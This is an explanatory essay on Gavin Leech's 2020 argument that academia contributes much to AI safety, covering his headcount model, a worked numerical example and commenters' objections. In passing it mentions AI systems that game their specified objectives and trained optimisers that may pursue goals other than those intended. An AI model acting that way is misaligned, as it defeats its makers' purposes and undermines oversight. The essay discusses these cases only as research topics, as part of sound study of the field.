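# Gavin Leech's case that academia contributes much to AI safety

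## How small AI safety was thought to be, and Leech's argument against it

AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from doing harm. Some of it deals with systems already in use, and some with hypothetical systems so capable that people could lose control of them. Much of the early work on loss of control came from people in or near effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out where money or labour does the most good. They usually described the field as tiny. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (July 2020), a post on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, Gavin Leech argued that they were counting too narrowly. He claimed that academics in neighbouring fields, most of whom would not have called themselves safety researchers, were contributing at least as much as the dedicated community, to within an order of magnitude.

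Leech was a PhD student at the time and declared this as a conflict of interest. He was highly confident that the academic contribution was notable but had low confidence in his numbers, many of which are Fermi estimates (rough products of guessed quantities).

### Why the size of the field mattered

EA ranks problems by their scale, how solvable they are, and how few resources they already receive (their neglectedness). Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. The first few researchers on a problem can pick the easiest and most valuable work, so the thousandth will probably add less than the tenth. If a problem turns out to have far more people working on it than people thought, the case for adding one more gets weaker, even though the problem is as serious as before. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice in the movement, used this reasoning. Its later profile *Preventing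 an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) claims that the work is very neglected and may well be tractable, and concludes from this that AI catastrophe may be the world's most pressing problem.

The figures behind such claims were very small. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put total funding for work on the risks from superintelligent machines at well under $10 million a year. A year later, in a profile for the same charity, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, Robert Wiblin (2017) estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. Wiblin contrasted this with the billions being spent on making AI more powerful.

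Leech opens with Wiblin's headcount and three other quotations. One is a 2019 figure from 80,000 Hours of less than $50 million a year. The quoted sentence covers both AI safety and work on global catastrophic biological risks, so the figure is an upper limit for AI safety. Another is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2016 described driving along the highway into some random city, past hundreds of company buildings, in one of which people might be designing a publicity campaign for a razor blade. Bostrom said that any one of those companies has more resources than humanity spends on AI safety. Leech writes that numbers like these helped convince him that AI safety was the best thing to work on.

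Leech's argument starts from the remaining quotation, Seb Farquhar's grand total of $9.09 million, which Leech dates to 2018. According to its footnote, the total leaves out anyone who works on verification, control, auditing or transparency "for other reasons". The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) has the same caveat but gives different totals, $6.56 million for 2016 and a loose forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. It counted projects that described themselves as focused on AI safety or that people in the field pointed out. It left out mainstream computer science that "might prove relevant", because such work is much harder to assess for relevance and to get budgets for.

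The total excluded mainstream work for reasons of measurement, not because anyone had examined that work and found it useless. But a reader who sees the total without its footnote will take it for everything the world spends on the problem, and Leech complains that the movement had been reading its figures in roughly that way.

### Whose work counts

Leech uses "EA safety" for the work of a community that includes independent researchers and organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Perhaps a third of this work happened at universities, and FHI was itself a university institute. He still counts that third as EA, because otherwise the same researchers would appear on both sides of the comparison. This choice also works against his thesis, since it excludes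 from academia's share the groups that most obviously do safety work, including FHI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Non-EA safety is then safety-relevant work by academics outside the community, whatever their motive.

Leech takes EA safety to be mostly about AGI alignment. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks, and aligning it means making sure that the actions of an extremely advanced system stay close enough to human-friendly goals. He uses a wider definition of safety for his own count, "anything which helps us solve the AGI control problem". Control also includes methods that don't change a system's values, such as tripwires that halt it.

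This is a test of results, unlike a more familiar test of aims. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the view that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. A statistician who studies bias in a lending algorithm passes the test of aims, but she passes Leech's only if her results bear on far more advanced systems. An engineer who makes an image classifier less sensitive to noise because customers complain may have no thought of preventing harm, but his work could still count for Leech, who calls this kind of thing de facto safety work. Most of the disagreement about Leech's post is about how much such work is worth.

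### The five steps

Leech's argument goes like this:

1. EA safety is small, even next to one academic subfield.
2. Work on making AI more capable overlaps with work on short-term safety, the safety of existing systems.
3. Short-term safety work overlaps with long-term safety work.
4. AI safety is therefore less neglected than the quoted figures imply.
5. If present trends continue, there is a good chance that academia will do more safety work over time and eventually dwarf EA's contribution.

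The claim about the size of EA safety is factual, and anyone can check it by counting people, although no central census existed. The claim that capabilities and short-term safety overlap is partly factual, because some research serves both, but estimating how much takes judgement. Whether short-term work helps in the long term was entirely a matter of judgement in 2020, because nobody could test a method on systems that did not exist.

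The conclusion about neglectedness follows if the overlaps are large enough and if measures of neglectedness should count unintended help. Commenters soon pointed out that almost every cause gets some help of that kind. Even if the conclusion holds, Leech's answer to whether AI safety should become a lower priority is "Probably not", because the field would still be extremely small compared with investment in AI capabilities and highly neglected relative to its importance. He wants people in the movement to correct their picture of who is doing useful work.

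Leech ends his argument with a forecast. He notes that in ten years, safety had moved from the fringe of the internet into great universities, with support, though often only verbal, from Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and other leading AI researchers. Junior academics seemed to him much friendlier to alignment than their seniors. He also expected the economic incentive to solve safety problems to grow as AI systems became more capable. He adds that all this depends on luck holding, and on people like him not discouraging investment by announcing victory.

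### Robustness and transparency

Leech's case for overlap rests mainly on two research areas, the simpler of which is robustness. A system that noise in the input can reliably break is unsafe and also not very good at its task, so fixing the fault is both safety work and capabilities work. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes robustness in terms of the quality and reliability of outcomes, which any developer wants.

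Leech later added an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Suppose someone trains a house-cleaning robot with a hand-written reward for removing dust. The robot may throw out dusty valuables or rip open a couch cushion to reach the dust inside, so nobody would want it in their house. The maker therefore has to solve a small alignment problem, getting the robot to pursue what the owner actually wants, before having a product to sell.

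Transparency, which Leech describes as more direct human access to the goals and properties of learned systems, has wider uses. It helps developers find out why a model fails, helps people check a system already in use, and might let them see whether a very advanced system has the goals they meant to give it. Many academics were working on it, and Leech calls it "a huge academic fad". He also notes that it is a core mechanism in 6 of the 11 live proposals for AGI alignment that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

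That count is decent evidence that alignment researchers needed transparency tools, but weaker evidence of academia's contribution, because academics may not have been building the tools those six proposals required. A method can explain a credit-scoring model well enough to satisfy its user and still reveal nothing about a more capable system's goals.

### How much carries over

Machine-learning (ML) safety can mean making existing systems safe for its own sake, or studying them as a stand-in for the problem of aligning an AGI. The second kind is called mid-term safety, and Leech cares about it most. He relies on a claim about this work that he calls the mid-term safety hypothesis, which has versions of several strengths.

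The weak form is that "at least some work on current systems will transfer to AGI alignment". This claim of direct technical transfer is more plausible the more the eventual AGI resembles present machine learning. It fits best with prosaic AGI, meaning advanced AI that developers build by scaling up known methods, with no new insight into intelligence. Leech lists eight researchers who seemed to him to give the view a lot of weight, including Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. He guessed this from their public statements and choices of work, without polling them.

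The very weak form doesn't require technical transfer, only that some current work will probably help in some way. Leech suggests that present work might give people AI tools for aligning an AGI, build up the field, or persuade doubters that the control problem is real. His example of persuasion is Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming, which collects cases where an AI system met its objective as literally stated but defeated the purpose. He had found the list helpful with sceptical specialists.

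Leech's supplementary notes also give a strong form of this view. It holds that aligning AGI requires empirical study of alignment in current systems, because the problem is so ill-defined and people are so bad at solving such problems by pure thought. This would make mid-term work indispensable, but the post's argument does not depend on the strong form.

The very weak form is hard to deny, but for the same reason it adds little to the argument. Both the very weak and weak forms are claims that "some" work helps, which would be true if one paper in ten thousand did, whereas a claim about neglectedness depends on how much work helps. Leech concedes that if short-term and long-term safety were separate classes of problem, and work on one had negligible impact on the other, the relevant share of academic research would be close to zero.

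Leech argues that research on present systems is not so separate from the long-term problem. He uses a concept from Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which calls an AI system prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed. A system could meet both conditions without human-level intelligence. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that destroys a much larger organism by getting past its immune system, without being cleverer than its host. Leech thinks this makes present systems closer to dangerous ones. Some systems were still improving steadily with scale in 2020, and if systems of that kind could become prepotent, research on them already bears on the long-term problem.

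### The neighbouring fields

Leech says people outside EA did most of the work in some alignment-relevant areas, including safe handovers and parts of algorithmic fairness. For the full range of areas, he relies on the taxonomy in ARCHES, where Critch and Krueger describe 29 research directions and sort them by how many people are delegating a task and to how many AI systems.

| Who delegates to what | Research directions in ARCHES |
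|---|---|
| One person, one AI system | Transparency and explainability; calibrated confidence; formal verification; AI-assisted deliberation; models of bounded rationality; preference learning; inference of human beliefs; models of human cognition; shutdown and handoff; corrigibility; deference to humans; game theory for agents that can inspect each other |
| One person, several AI systems | Coordination models; interpretable machine language; detection of relationships between agents; hierarchical reporting; hierarchical learning with humans in the loop; purpose inheritance; ethics learning; self-indication uncertainty |
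| Several people, one AI system | Privacy for operating committees; models of committee deliberation; moderation of disagreements about beliefs; resolution of disagreements about plans; shared control over execution |
| Several people, several AI systems | Criteria for overseeing capacity; social contract learning; security against reimplementation; human-compatible equilibria |

Many of the entries in the top row match established academic topics. Calibration means that when a system puts 90% confidence on its answers, about 90% of them are right, which also tells an operator when the system ought to hand over. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification. In preference learning a system infers what a person wants from evidence such as that person's choices. A handoff is what an aircraft's autopilot has to do before it can safely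 switch off, and a corrigible system is one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. (Leech treats safe handovers and corrigibility as one area; ARCHES has them as two.)

The 29 do not include fairness, which Critch and Krueger discuss as a present-day ethical problem that could become a matter of existential safety if AI gains much more influence over the world. Leech calls his own list a sample from machine learning, robotics and game theory, and thinks that social science, decision theory and work on moral uncertainty could be just as relevant. In his notes he also expresses fondness for safety-critical engineering, whose practitioners build machines that sometimes cause less than one death per billion hours of operation.

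ARCHES supports Leech on one point, since Critch and Krueger expect researchers to pursue many of its directions for reasons unrelated to existential safety. But they chose each direction for its potential to help, and they don't guarantee that any will. They warn that a technique that works on present systems but fails on stronger ones could do harm by creating a false sense of security. According to the LessWrong post *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, this is the side effect that comes up most often across the 29 directions.

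The fields also differ in usefulness. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch later gave existing research areas admittedly subjective scores for how much they help existential safety. Interpretability, which is close to what Leech means by transparency, got 8 out of 10, fairness got 6, and preference learning and robustness to unfamiliar data each got 1. If Critch is right, one of Leech's two main examples is among the most useful things academics do for long-term safety, and the other is close to useless for it. Leech admitted in his notes that the fields differ in relevance and that he did not know how to weight them. His numerical model therefore uses one relevance share for all of academic AI and one 80% discount for work not aimed at AGI.

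## The 2020 estimate, step by step

Leech compares the number of people in EA safety with a discounted number of academics whose work happens to help. He built two models of this comparison in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool whose cells can hold ranges instead of single numbers. The top-down model starts with large populations and filters them. In the bottom-up model, which he calls incomplete, he tries to count people directly. He used it to check that the top-down results were roughly sensible.

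### The size of EA safety

Leech used four lists as reference points. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, and he knew of 37 who worked on the subject full-time. A review of 2019 by the writer Larks covered about 110 AI researchers, most of whom Leech would describe as EA or close to it. 80,000 Hours ran an AI safety mailing group with 400 members, almost all junior. AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in the field, had 778 entries.

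The lists overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. They also measure different things. Larks wrote for donors choosing between alignment organisations, according to the Alignment Newsletter, and covered work from December 2018 to November 2019. That list could easily miss someone who spent the year on an unfinished project. AI Watch, by contrast, includes too many people. Its developer, Issa Rice, had no firm criteria for inclusion and added office managers as well as researchers. When Rice couldn't tell which of an organisation's employees worked on safety, he included all of them. Leech warns that the 778 include many inactive people and many who work on existential risk in general.

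About 110 seems a fair figure, though it may be generous as a count of full-time researchers. Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) collected earlier estimates of about 50 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. Leech suspected that his estimate of EA safety was a bit low, because not everyone who enters the field announces it. But the field also had a lot of hobbyists, so his top-down model takes everyone in EA and filters them by interest in AI risk, whether they do direct work, and how much of their time goes to safety.

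### The relevance share

On the academic side, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* puts the number of computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. Leech calls this figure rough and suggests in his notes that someone with a lot of time could improve it by collecting author names from the preprint archive that carries most AI papers.

The figure depends on who counts as an AI researcher. McAleese mentions a claim by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours that more than 100,000 researchers, inside and outside universities, work on AI capabilities. McAleese would put the number far lower, counting only people who advance the state of the art. Leech's broader count makes sense for his purpose, since a researcher can do useful work on transparency without advancing the state of the art. But the average person in his count is probably less relevant to AGI.

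Leech estimates the relevant fraction from four quantities:

- **C** is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities.
- **S** is the share that goes into short-term safety.
- **CS** is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- **SL** is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

The relevance share, SR, is then

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

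Capabilities work, such as much of the research on robustness, has to pass both overlap filters, so its contribution is C × CS × SL. Work already on short-term safety only has to pass the second, so its contribution is S × SL. Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives the size of non-EA safety before any discount.

Because SL multiplies every term, we can also write the formula as SR = SL × (C × CS + S). The part in parentheses is the share of academic AI that helps with short-term safety, and SL expresses the mid-term safety hypothesis as a number.

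The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that a by-product of capabilities research is as likely to carry over to AGI as research done for safety. That seems doubtful, though it's hard to say how large the difference is. The second is that academic work can help with long-term safety only through short-term safety. A theorem about ideal agents that does nothing for present systems therefore counts for zero, which makes the estimate too low.

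Leech does not state his values for C, S, CS and SL in the text. He says that none of them is obvious and that he tried to estimate them in the linked Guesstimate model. He describes the output interval as vast but shows it only as an image. He asks readers to put in their own values before drawing conclusions.

### A worked example

The inputs here are illustrative and are not Leech's. Suppose that there are 90,000 academics, that C is 95%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. Then:

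- C × CS × SL = 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.475%
- S × SL = 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%
- SR = 0.475% + 0.2% = 0.675%

That share of 90,000 is equivalent to about 608 people working full-time on relevant research, because the percentages are shares of work. About 6,080 academics who each spent a tenth of their time on it would give the same result. Leech's 80% discount reduces this to the equivalent of about 122 people working directly on AGI alignment. On these inputs, academia contributes slightly more than EA safety, which has roughly 110 people.

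If SL is 1% instead of 10%, the 122 become 12, and academia contributes about a ninth as much as EA. It would be hard to say with any confidence which of those two values is closer to the truth. The other inputs matter too, but less:

| Change to the example | SR | Relevant academics | Equivalents after the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.675% | 608 | 122 |
| S is 1%, not 2% | 0.575% | 518 | 104 |
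| CS is 1%, not 5% | 0.295% | 266 | 53 |
| CS is 10%, not 5% | 1.15% | 1,035 | 207 |
| SL is 1%, not 10% | 0.0675% | 61 | 12 |
| SL is 50%, not 10% | 3.375% | 3,038 | 608 |

Within Leech's range, the size of academia affects the result least. Going from 84,000 academics to 103,000 only raises the result from 113 to 139. Better evidence about SL would therefore do much more to settle the argument than a better count of computer scientists.

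Running the calculation backwards gives the SR that academia needs to match EA. With 90,000 academics and an 80% discount, academia equals 110 EA researchers if SR is about 0.61%, or roughly one hour in every 164 that academics spend on AI. To come within a factor of ten of EA, academia needs only one hour in about 1,640. This is probably the most persuasive way to put Leech's case. Academic AI is around 800 times the size of EA safety, so even a tiny relevant fraction is a substantial amount of work. The required share also depends on the EA headcount. Academia reaches parity at about 0.21% if the right comparison is the 37 full-time posters, and at about 2.2% if it's all 400 members of the mailing group.

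Uncertainty about several inputs also compounds. If SL could be anywhere from 1% to 30% and CS anywhere from 1% to 20%, with the rest of the example unchanged, the answer ranges from about 5 equivalents to about 1,130. Leech says his model's variance makes its mean outputs untrustworthy. When Benjamin Hilton adapted the method in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), the 90% interval for technical safety still ran from 125 to 1,848 full-time equivalents.

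Leech takes some comfort that he "didn't quite manage to zero out the lower bound" of his interval, even with conservative choices. This is little comfort, because the formula multiplies and adds percentages, so its result must be above zero as long as every percentage is. The low end matters only if it is anywhere near EA's contribution.

### Can an 80% discount give a lower bound?

Leech applies the discount because he thinks people in EA safety who are cynical about academia have a point. Academics face a lot of paperwork, as well as pressure to publish quickly, think short-term and conform. They often emphasise only the good effects of their work. He also complains of a dogma that researchers should disclose everything, and cites GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first released only in part, for fear of misuse. If alignment is still "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers haven't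 yet agreed on its basic concepts and methods, the usual academic work of solving well-defined puzzles may not get very far.

Leech discounts adjacent academic work by 80% "for the sake of argument", so one unit of it is worth a fifth of a unit of explicit AGI work. He considers this discount very high. In his notes he says that machine learning seems a comparatively healthy field, so the right discount shouldn't be enormous, but that he found direct evidence hard to get.

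Leech's model omits much that would have raised the academic total. It excludes every discipline outside technical AI. It also excludes industry, although he cites an estimate from the AI Index, an annual report on the field, that commercial AI research was about 10% as large as academic research by number of papers. He leaves out academia's better supply of senior researchers, which matters because EA safety seemed to him short of people able to train juniors. He also leaves out universities' access to government-scale funding, and the average academic's hundreds of students, chances to influence policy, and say in how the field regards alignment.

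Leaving out things that could only add to the total is a valid way to reach a lower bound, but their effect can be small compared with that of an error in the discount. In the worked example, adding industry at a tenth of academia's size, with the same relevance and discount, raises 122 to about 134. Raising the discount from 80% to 98% cuts 122 to 12, as the tenfold cut in SL did. Mentors and policy influence might be worth more than industry, but Leech gives no numbers for them.

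So the 80% discount gives a lower bound only if the true discount is no higher, which several commenters on the post did not accept. The estimate still implies that academia's contribution is of the same order as EA's if adjacent work is worth at least a fifth as much as work aimed at AGI and the relevance share is about half a percent or more. That is an interesting result, but neither condition is based on a measurement.

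It also isn't quite clear what the discount is supposed to cover. Leech says he relies on the overlap parameters to capture the effect of "actually trying to solve the problem", and adds that this might not be apt. If SL includes only research that really does carry over to AGI, it already excludes useless papers, and a further 80% discount looks high. But if SL includes everything on a relevant topic, such as all transparency research, the discount has to remove the papers that never help anyone with AGI, and 80% may be too low.

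Leech wonders whether "average academia is to research as the average charity is to impact", which would be the worst case for his argument. People in EA tend to think the best charities do many times more good than typical ones, largely because so few charities choose their work by its impact. If research is like that, aiming at the problem could matter by far more than a factor of five. He thinks the question of how often scientists solve a problem inadvertently deserves its own post.

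Academia could also do harm, a possibility Leech says he hasn't thought about much. Researchers with short-term concerns might crowd out those with long-term ones, or academics might publish information that is dangerous to spread. A true lower bound on academia's net effect could therefore be negative, which the formula can't represent because it contains only positive shares.

### Checking the model against examples

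If the model is roughly right, there should be a lot of mainstream research with implications for alignment. Leech looked for examples, though not systematically.

Two of these are theories of ideal machines. AIXI (2000) is a mathematical description of an optimal learning agent. The agent considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, favours the simpler ones, and acts to get the most expected reward. No real computer could run it, but theorists can use it to reason about what an extremely capable agent would do. A Gödel machine (2003) is a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Leech calls it the limit case of verified self-improvement.

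Several more concern how a machine can learn what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, which he dates to 2004–2016, a system observes behaviour and infers the goals behind it. Leech calls this model limited but fruitful for thinking about how an AI might learn human values. Imitation learning skips the inference and copies demonstrations. In TAMER (2009), a person signals approval or disapproval as an agent acts, and the agent learns to predict those signals. In active reward learning (2014), a system chooses which of its attempts a person should rate.

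Leech also lists empowerment (2005), which quantifies an agent's control by measuring how much its actions can affect what it will later observe. Adversarial training (2015) improves a model by training it on inputs designed to fool it, and he notes a use for it in AI safety debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. He includes Michael Wooldridge's work on game theory and social choice among artificial agents. As an example of an institution, he gives the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment.

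These examples are good evidence that people outside EA have produced ideas that alignment researchers use, but much weaker evidence of how much such work there is. AIXI and Gödel machines don't fit the formula very well, since neither did much to make existing systems safer, and the formula gives no credit to work that skips that step. The examples also come from about two decades of research, whereas the model concerns the number of people working in 2020.

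Leech uses Larks's review for EA's output. It identified about 50 paper-sized pieces of work in 2019, excluding MIRI's private research. He thinks two of them, Comprehensive AI Services and work on mesa-optimisers, seem more significant than anything on his academic list. Comprehensive AI Services is Eric Drexler's account of advanced AI as a collection of services for separate tasks instead of a single agent. Mesa-optimisers are trained systems that have themselves become optimisers, possibly with goals that differ from the ones their makers trained them on. Leech adds that EA researchers had produced similarly important work in other recent years, including debate and quantilizers (agents that choose at random among their better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one).

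This admission is awkward for Leech's argument that the two contributions are of similar size, but the comparison is between a nearly exhaustive list and whatever work Leech happened to know about. Academic work was also easier to miss. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) barely covers interpretability or adversarial examples, because Shah hadn't followed those fields closely enough to summarise them.

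A comment on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of papers about the safety of transformative AI, gives a more specific example. The list included AugMix, a paper with co-authors at DeepMind, but not *Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which had the same first author, the same publication year and four times the citations. The commenter attributed this to the list's bias towards large organisations. Citations don't measure value for alignment, but anyone who compares the two communities by their bibliographies will tend to find more work from familiar institutions.

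### Leech's caveats and conclusion

The estimate depends heavily on what kind of AGI arrives and when. Leech tells readers to consider how likely they think prosaic AGI is, whether anyone could align it, and whether real progress can come only from agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. Someone confident that agent foundations is the only route should set SL very low.

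Timelines also matter, though the formula has no variable for them. If AGI is very close, Leech thinks people should find something better to do than pursue an academic career. If it's a hundred years away, even someone with a low opinion of universities can expect them to contribute a lot. But short timelines might also make academic work more valuable, since an AGI that arrives soon is more likely to resemble present systems.

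The headcounts also ignore differences in research quality, which Leech did not try to estimate. He says that intellectual impact does not grow in proportion to the number of people, and that he wrongly treats every institution outside EA as equally good for safety work. He also acknowledges that mature fields such as physics seem to get much less out of each additional researcher, so a reader who thinks academia is very inefficient may not be persuaded by the number of academics alone.

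In academia's favour, Leech's notes cite work by Mackenzie and Hidysmith suggesting that university researchers produced perhaps 80% of the insights behind the AI capabilities of the time. This figure is unrelated to the 80% discount. Leech grants that alignment may suit academics less well because it is speculative, weird and short of evidence. Still, he thinks their record creates a presumption that they get things done "once they wake up", which sceptics need evidence to overcome.

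The presumption is reasonable but not very strong. Capabilities researchers can usually see whether a new method beats the old one on a test, but in 2020 there was no comparable test for whether a method would align an AGI. Universities also did not always make the breakthroughs within their reach. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that the foundations of AI came from academia, but that OpenAI made the advances behind GPT in 2018, when an academic could have afforded the few processors needed to train a language model.

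Leech still thinks the priority of AI safety probably doesn't change. A judge who commended the post in *EA Forum Prize winners for July 2020* (2020) liked its quantitative models but was unsure what to make of its tentative conclusions. Leech says the model can't be used to choose which projects to support, and that he barely discusses one key quantity, the ratio of capabilities work to alignment work. Cutting investment in capabilities seems prohibitively hard to him, so he suggests that a large and credible academic field of alignment could draw some researchers away from capabilities instead. In his notes, he is wary of this because one more academic will probably do more for capabilities than for alignment.

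## Objections in the comment thread and the replies

Most commenters on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* accepted that some academic work helps with AGI alignment, but they disagreed with Leech about how much it helps and what that means for someone deciding where to work. The post won fourth place, worth $200, in the EA Forum Prize for July 2020. In the announcement, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2020) praised it for laying out both sides of a debate more than trying to persuade.

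In a later comment summing up the responses, Leech concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". He wrote that the model could be extremely useful if anyone could replace the headcount with a measure of productivity on the real problem ("Any proxy at all"). But it's hard to separate the argument fully from the numbers, since its importance depends on them.

### Is 80% too small a discount?

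Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought it more likely that Leech's 80% discount on adjacent academic work was too small. He argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people working on something else will probably not help much with some of the core problems. He would much rather have the previous ten years of EA safety than the previous ten years of non-EA safety, and another commenter specifically agreed with that judgement.

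Shlegeris suggested working backwards, by judging how much of the total value each side had produced and then calculating the discount that implies. He guessed that EA safety does about 70% of the work when weighted by value. In the worked example from the previous section, academia supplies the equivalent of 608 people on relevant research and EA safety has 110. If those 110 people produce 70% of the value, academia's 30% equals the work of about 47 EA researchers. Each of the 608 is then worth about 8% of an EA researcher, a discount of about 92%.

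The 92% discount depends on the estimate of 608 relevant people in academia, which is a product of illustrative guesses. If only 1% of short-term safety work carries over to the long term, academia has about 61 relevant people, and the same 70% share implies a discount of only 22%. Shlegeris's judgement about shares has the advantage of not needing a relevance formula, but it requires someone to judge the value of two bodies of research. His guess also supports Leech more than it appears to, because a 70 to 30 split means that academia contributes 43% as much as EA safety, well within the order of magnitude that Leech was claiming.

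Leech agreed that weighting by value would clearly be better and said he had used headcount because it was relatively easy. He asked Shlegeris whether any reviews of alignment contributions existed. He would have liked a collection of the field's main insights, like one that existed for AI in general, but hadn't had time to make it.

Shlegeris also thought Leech's own examples weakened his case, since two pieces of EA work from a single year seemed more important than nine academic contributions from about two decades. Leech answered that the nine were just notable things he had happened across, and that his optimism came partly from the thought "if even I could come up with 9...". This explains why the list is short, but not why the two best items came from the much smaller group. A longer academic list would help his case only if the additions were better than the original nine. One commenter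 suggested looking at researchers who won grants in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for AI safety research, since a number of them were non-EA academics. But applicants for an AI safety grant are at least partly aiming at the problem, so they are weaker evidence about research that helps by accident.

Leech and Shlegeris also disagreed about mentoring. Leech had counted senior researchers among academia's advantages, but Shlegeris had the impression that most people doing safety research at universities had advisors who didn't have very smart thoughts about long-term alignment. Leech replied that their underlying disagreement might be about how well general research skills transfer to alignment. He had tacitly assumed that they transfer fairly well.

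A commenter signing as Vojta asked how much usefulness research loses when the researcher doesn't know about the risk it could help with. His example was embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. He was very uncertain, and thought the loss might be only 10% but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. In the worked example, that range makes academia equivalent to between 12 and 547 EA researchers.

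Vojta saw this as the main potential argument against the usefulness of academia, but he didn't conclude that people should ignore academics. If the wrong motive removes 98% of the value, then changing an academic's motive makes their work fifty times as useful. In the worked example, convincing 12 of the 608 would double academia's contribution. A very large discount therefore lowers Leech's estimate but strengthens the case for outreach to universities. This assumes that a convinced academic becomes as useful as someone already in the field, and that people can be convinced without much effort. Vojta mentioned Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples as one good way to convince them.

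### Other causes get indirect help too

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with Leech's central point but noted that it applies to most of the problems his organisation works on. He argued that learning about outsiders' help should lower AI safety's priority only if AI safety gets more of this help than other causes do. He expected the effect to be larger for causes that look very small. He thought AI safety would probably look less neglected relative to climate change, but maybe not relative to global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most. He concluded more generally that extremely neglected causes are not as good as they first seem.

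Commenters on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quoted an earlier framework from 80,000 Hours for comparing problems. It distinguishes direct effort, by groups consciously working on a problem, from indirect effort, which is help from other work. For example, few people research the causes of ageing directly, but biomedical research as a whole is enormous and has probably produced most of the progress on preventing ageing.

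Even so, 80,000 Hours usually scores only direct effort when it rates neglectedness, because indirect effort is hard to measure and harder to adjust for usefulness. It accounts for indirect effort in the solvability score instead. If most of the effective work on a problem is indirect, a large increase in direct effort won't solve the problem much faster, so its solvability score should be lower. Counting all effort, weighted by how well directed it is, should give roughly the same answer if both scores use the same count.

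In the worked example, academia's discounted contribution is 122, which added to the 110 direct researchers makes a total effort of 232. Adding 11 people raises direct effort by 10% but total effort by only 4.7%. Either figure can be used for neglectedness, but using the 10% requires a lower estimate of solvability, because a 10% rise in direct effort produces only about half as much progress as it would if nobody else were helping. The 4.7% already includes that correction. If equal percentage increases in total effort bring equal progress, using the 10% while judging solvability as if the 110 were everyone overstates the value of another researcher by a factor of about 2.1. That error is worth correcting but would rarely change which problem someone thinks is most important, which fits with Leech's own "Probably not".

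Another commenter granted that Leech's conclusion was "literally true" but doubted that it mattered. The commenter noted that academia has a huge field studying animals, and that some of its research is relevant to animal sentience and farming, but thought it would be weird to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected. The ageing analogy supports the opposite conclusion, because biomedical researchers study the same cells and diseases that someone trying to slow ageing has to understand, whereas most research on animals does little to change how anyone treats them. Whether AI safety is more like ageing or animal welfare depends on how much of the work on present systems carries over to AGI, and the commenter suspected that most of the areas on Leech's list wouldn't matter much for AGI.

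Leech accepted that the ranking of causes would stay the same if every cause got the same degree of indirect help. But he thought the absolute level still mattered, and not only for judging timelines or how replaceable each researcher is. People in safety also need a working model of their own field, and a large part of that is whether "a giant wave of thousands of smart people" is coming. This seems right, though it answers a different question from Todd's. Someone choosing between AI safety and climate change needs the relative figures, while someone in AI safety choosing between interpretability and agent foundations would want to know which of the two those people will work on.

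### A growing field and the core problem

One commenter also expected the right discount for core alignment problems to be higher than 80%, perhaps much higher. In the commenter's model, research can improve the wider field, by producing basic models, general tools and good practices and by making the subject easier to learn, or it can address the problem directly. A well-developed field helps a lot with any adjacent problem, so it deserves part of the credit when someone solves one. But a hard problem that the field isn't focused on still needs dedicated work.

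In this model, general work has diminishing returns. As a field grows, it branches out, and more and more of its researchers work on branches that lead away from any particular neighbouring problem. The field would still solve that problem eventually, but less and less efficiently. The commenter therefore expected that past work in AI had contributed significantly to alignment, but that future work should be increasingly discounted unless alignment became one of the field's main concerns. On this view, returns to general academia would diminish much faster than returns to EA safety research. The commenter was unsure how to model the areas a field does focus on, or how likely one of them was to be close to alignment.

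This challenges Leech's forecast that academia will eventually dwarf EA. His formula uses a fixed discount, so doubling the number of academics doubles their contribution. If the commenter is right, their contribution would less than double, and extrapolating from the growth of academic AI would overstate future help. But Leech also based his forecast on academics becoming more interested in alignment itself, which is the exception the commenter allowed for. The commenter who raised animal welfare strongly agreed with the forecast, provided that it included industry, because they thought industry might get involved without academia ever doing so.

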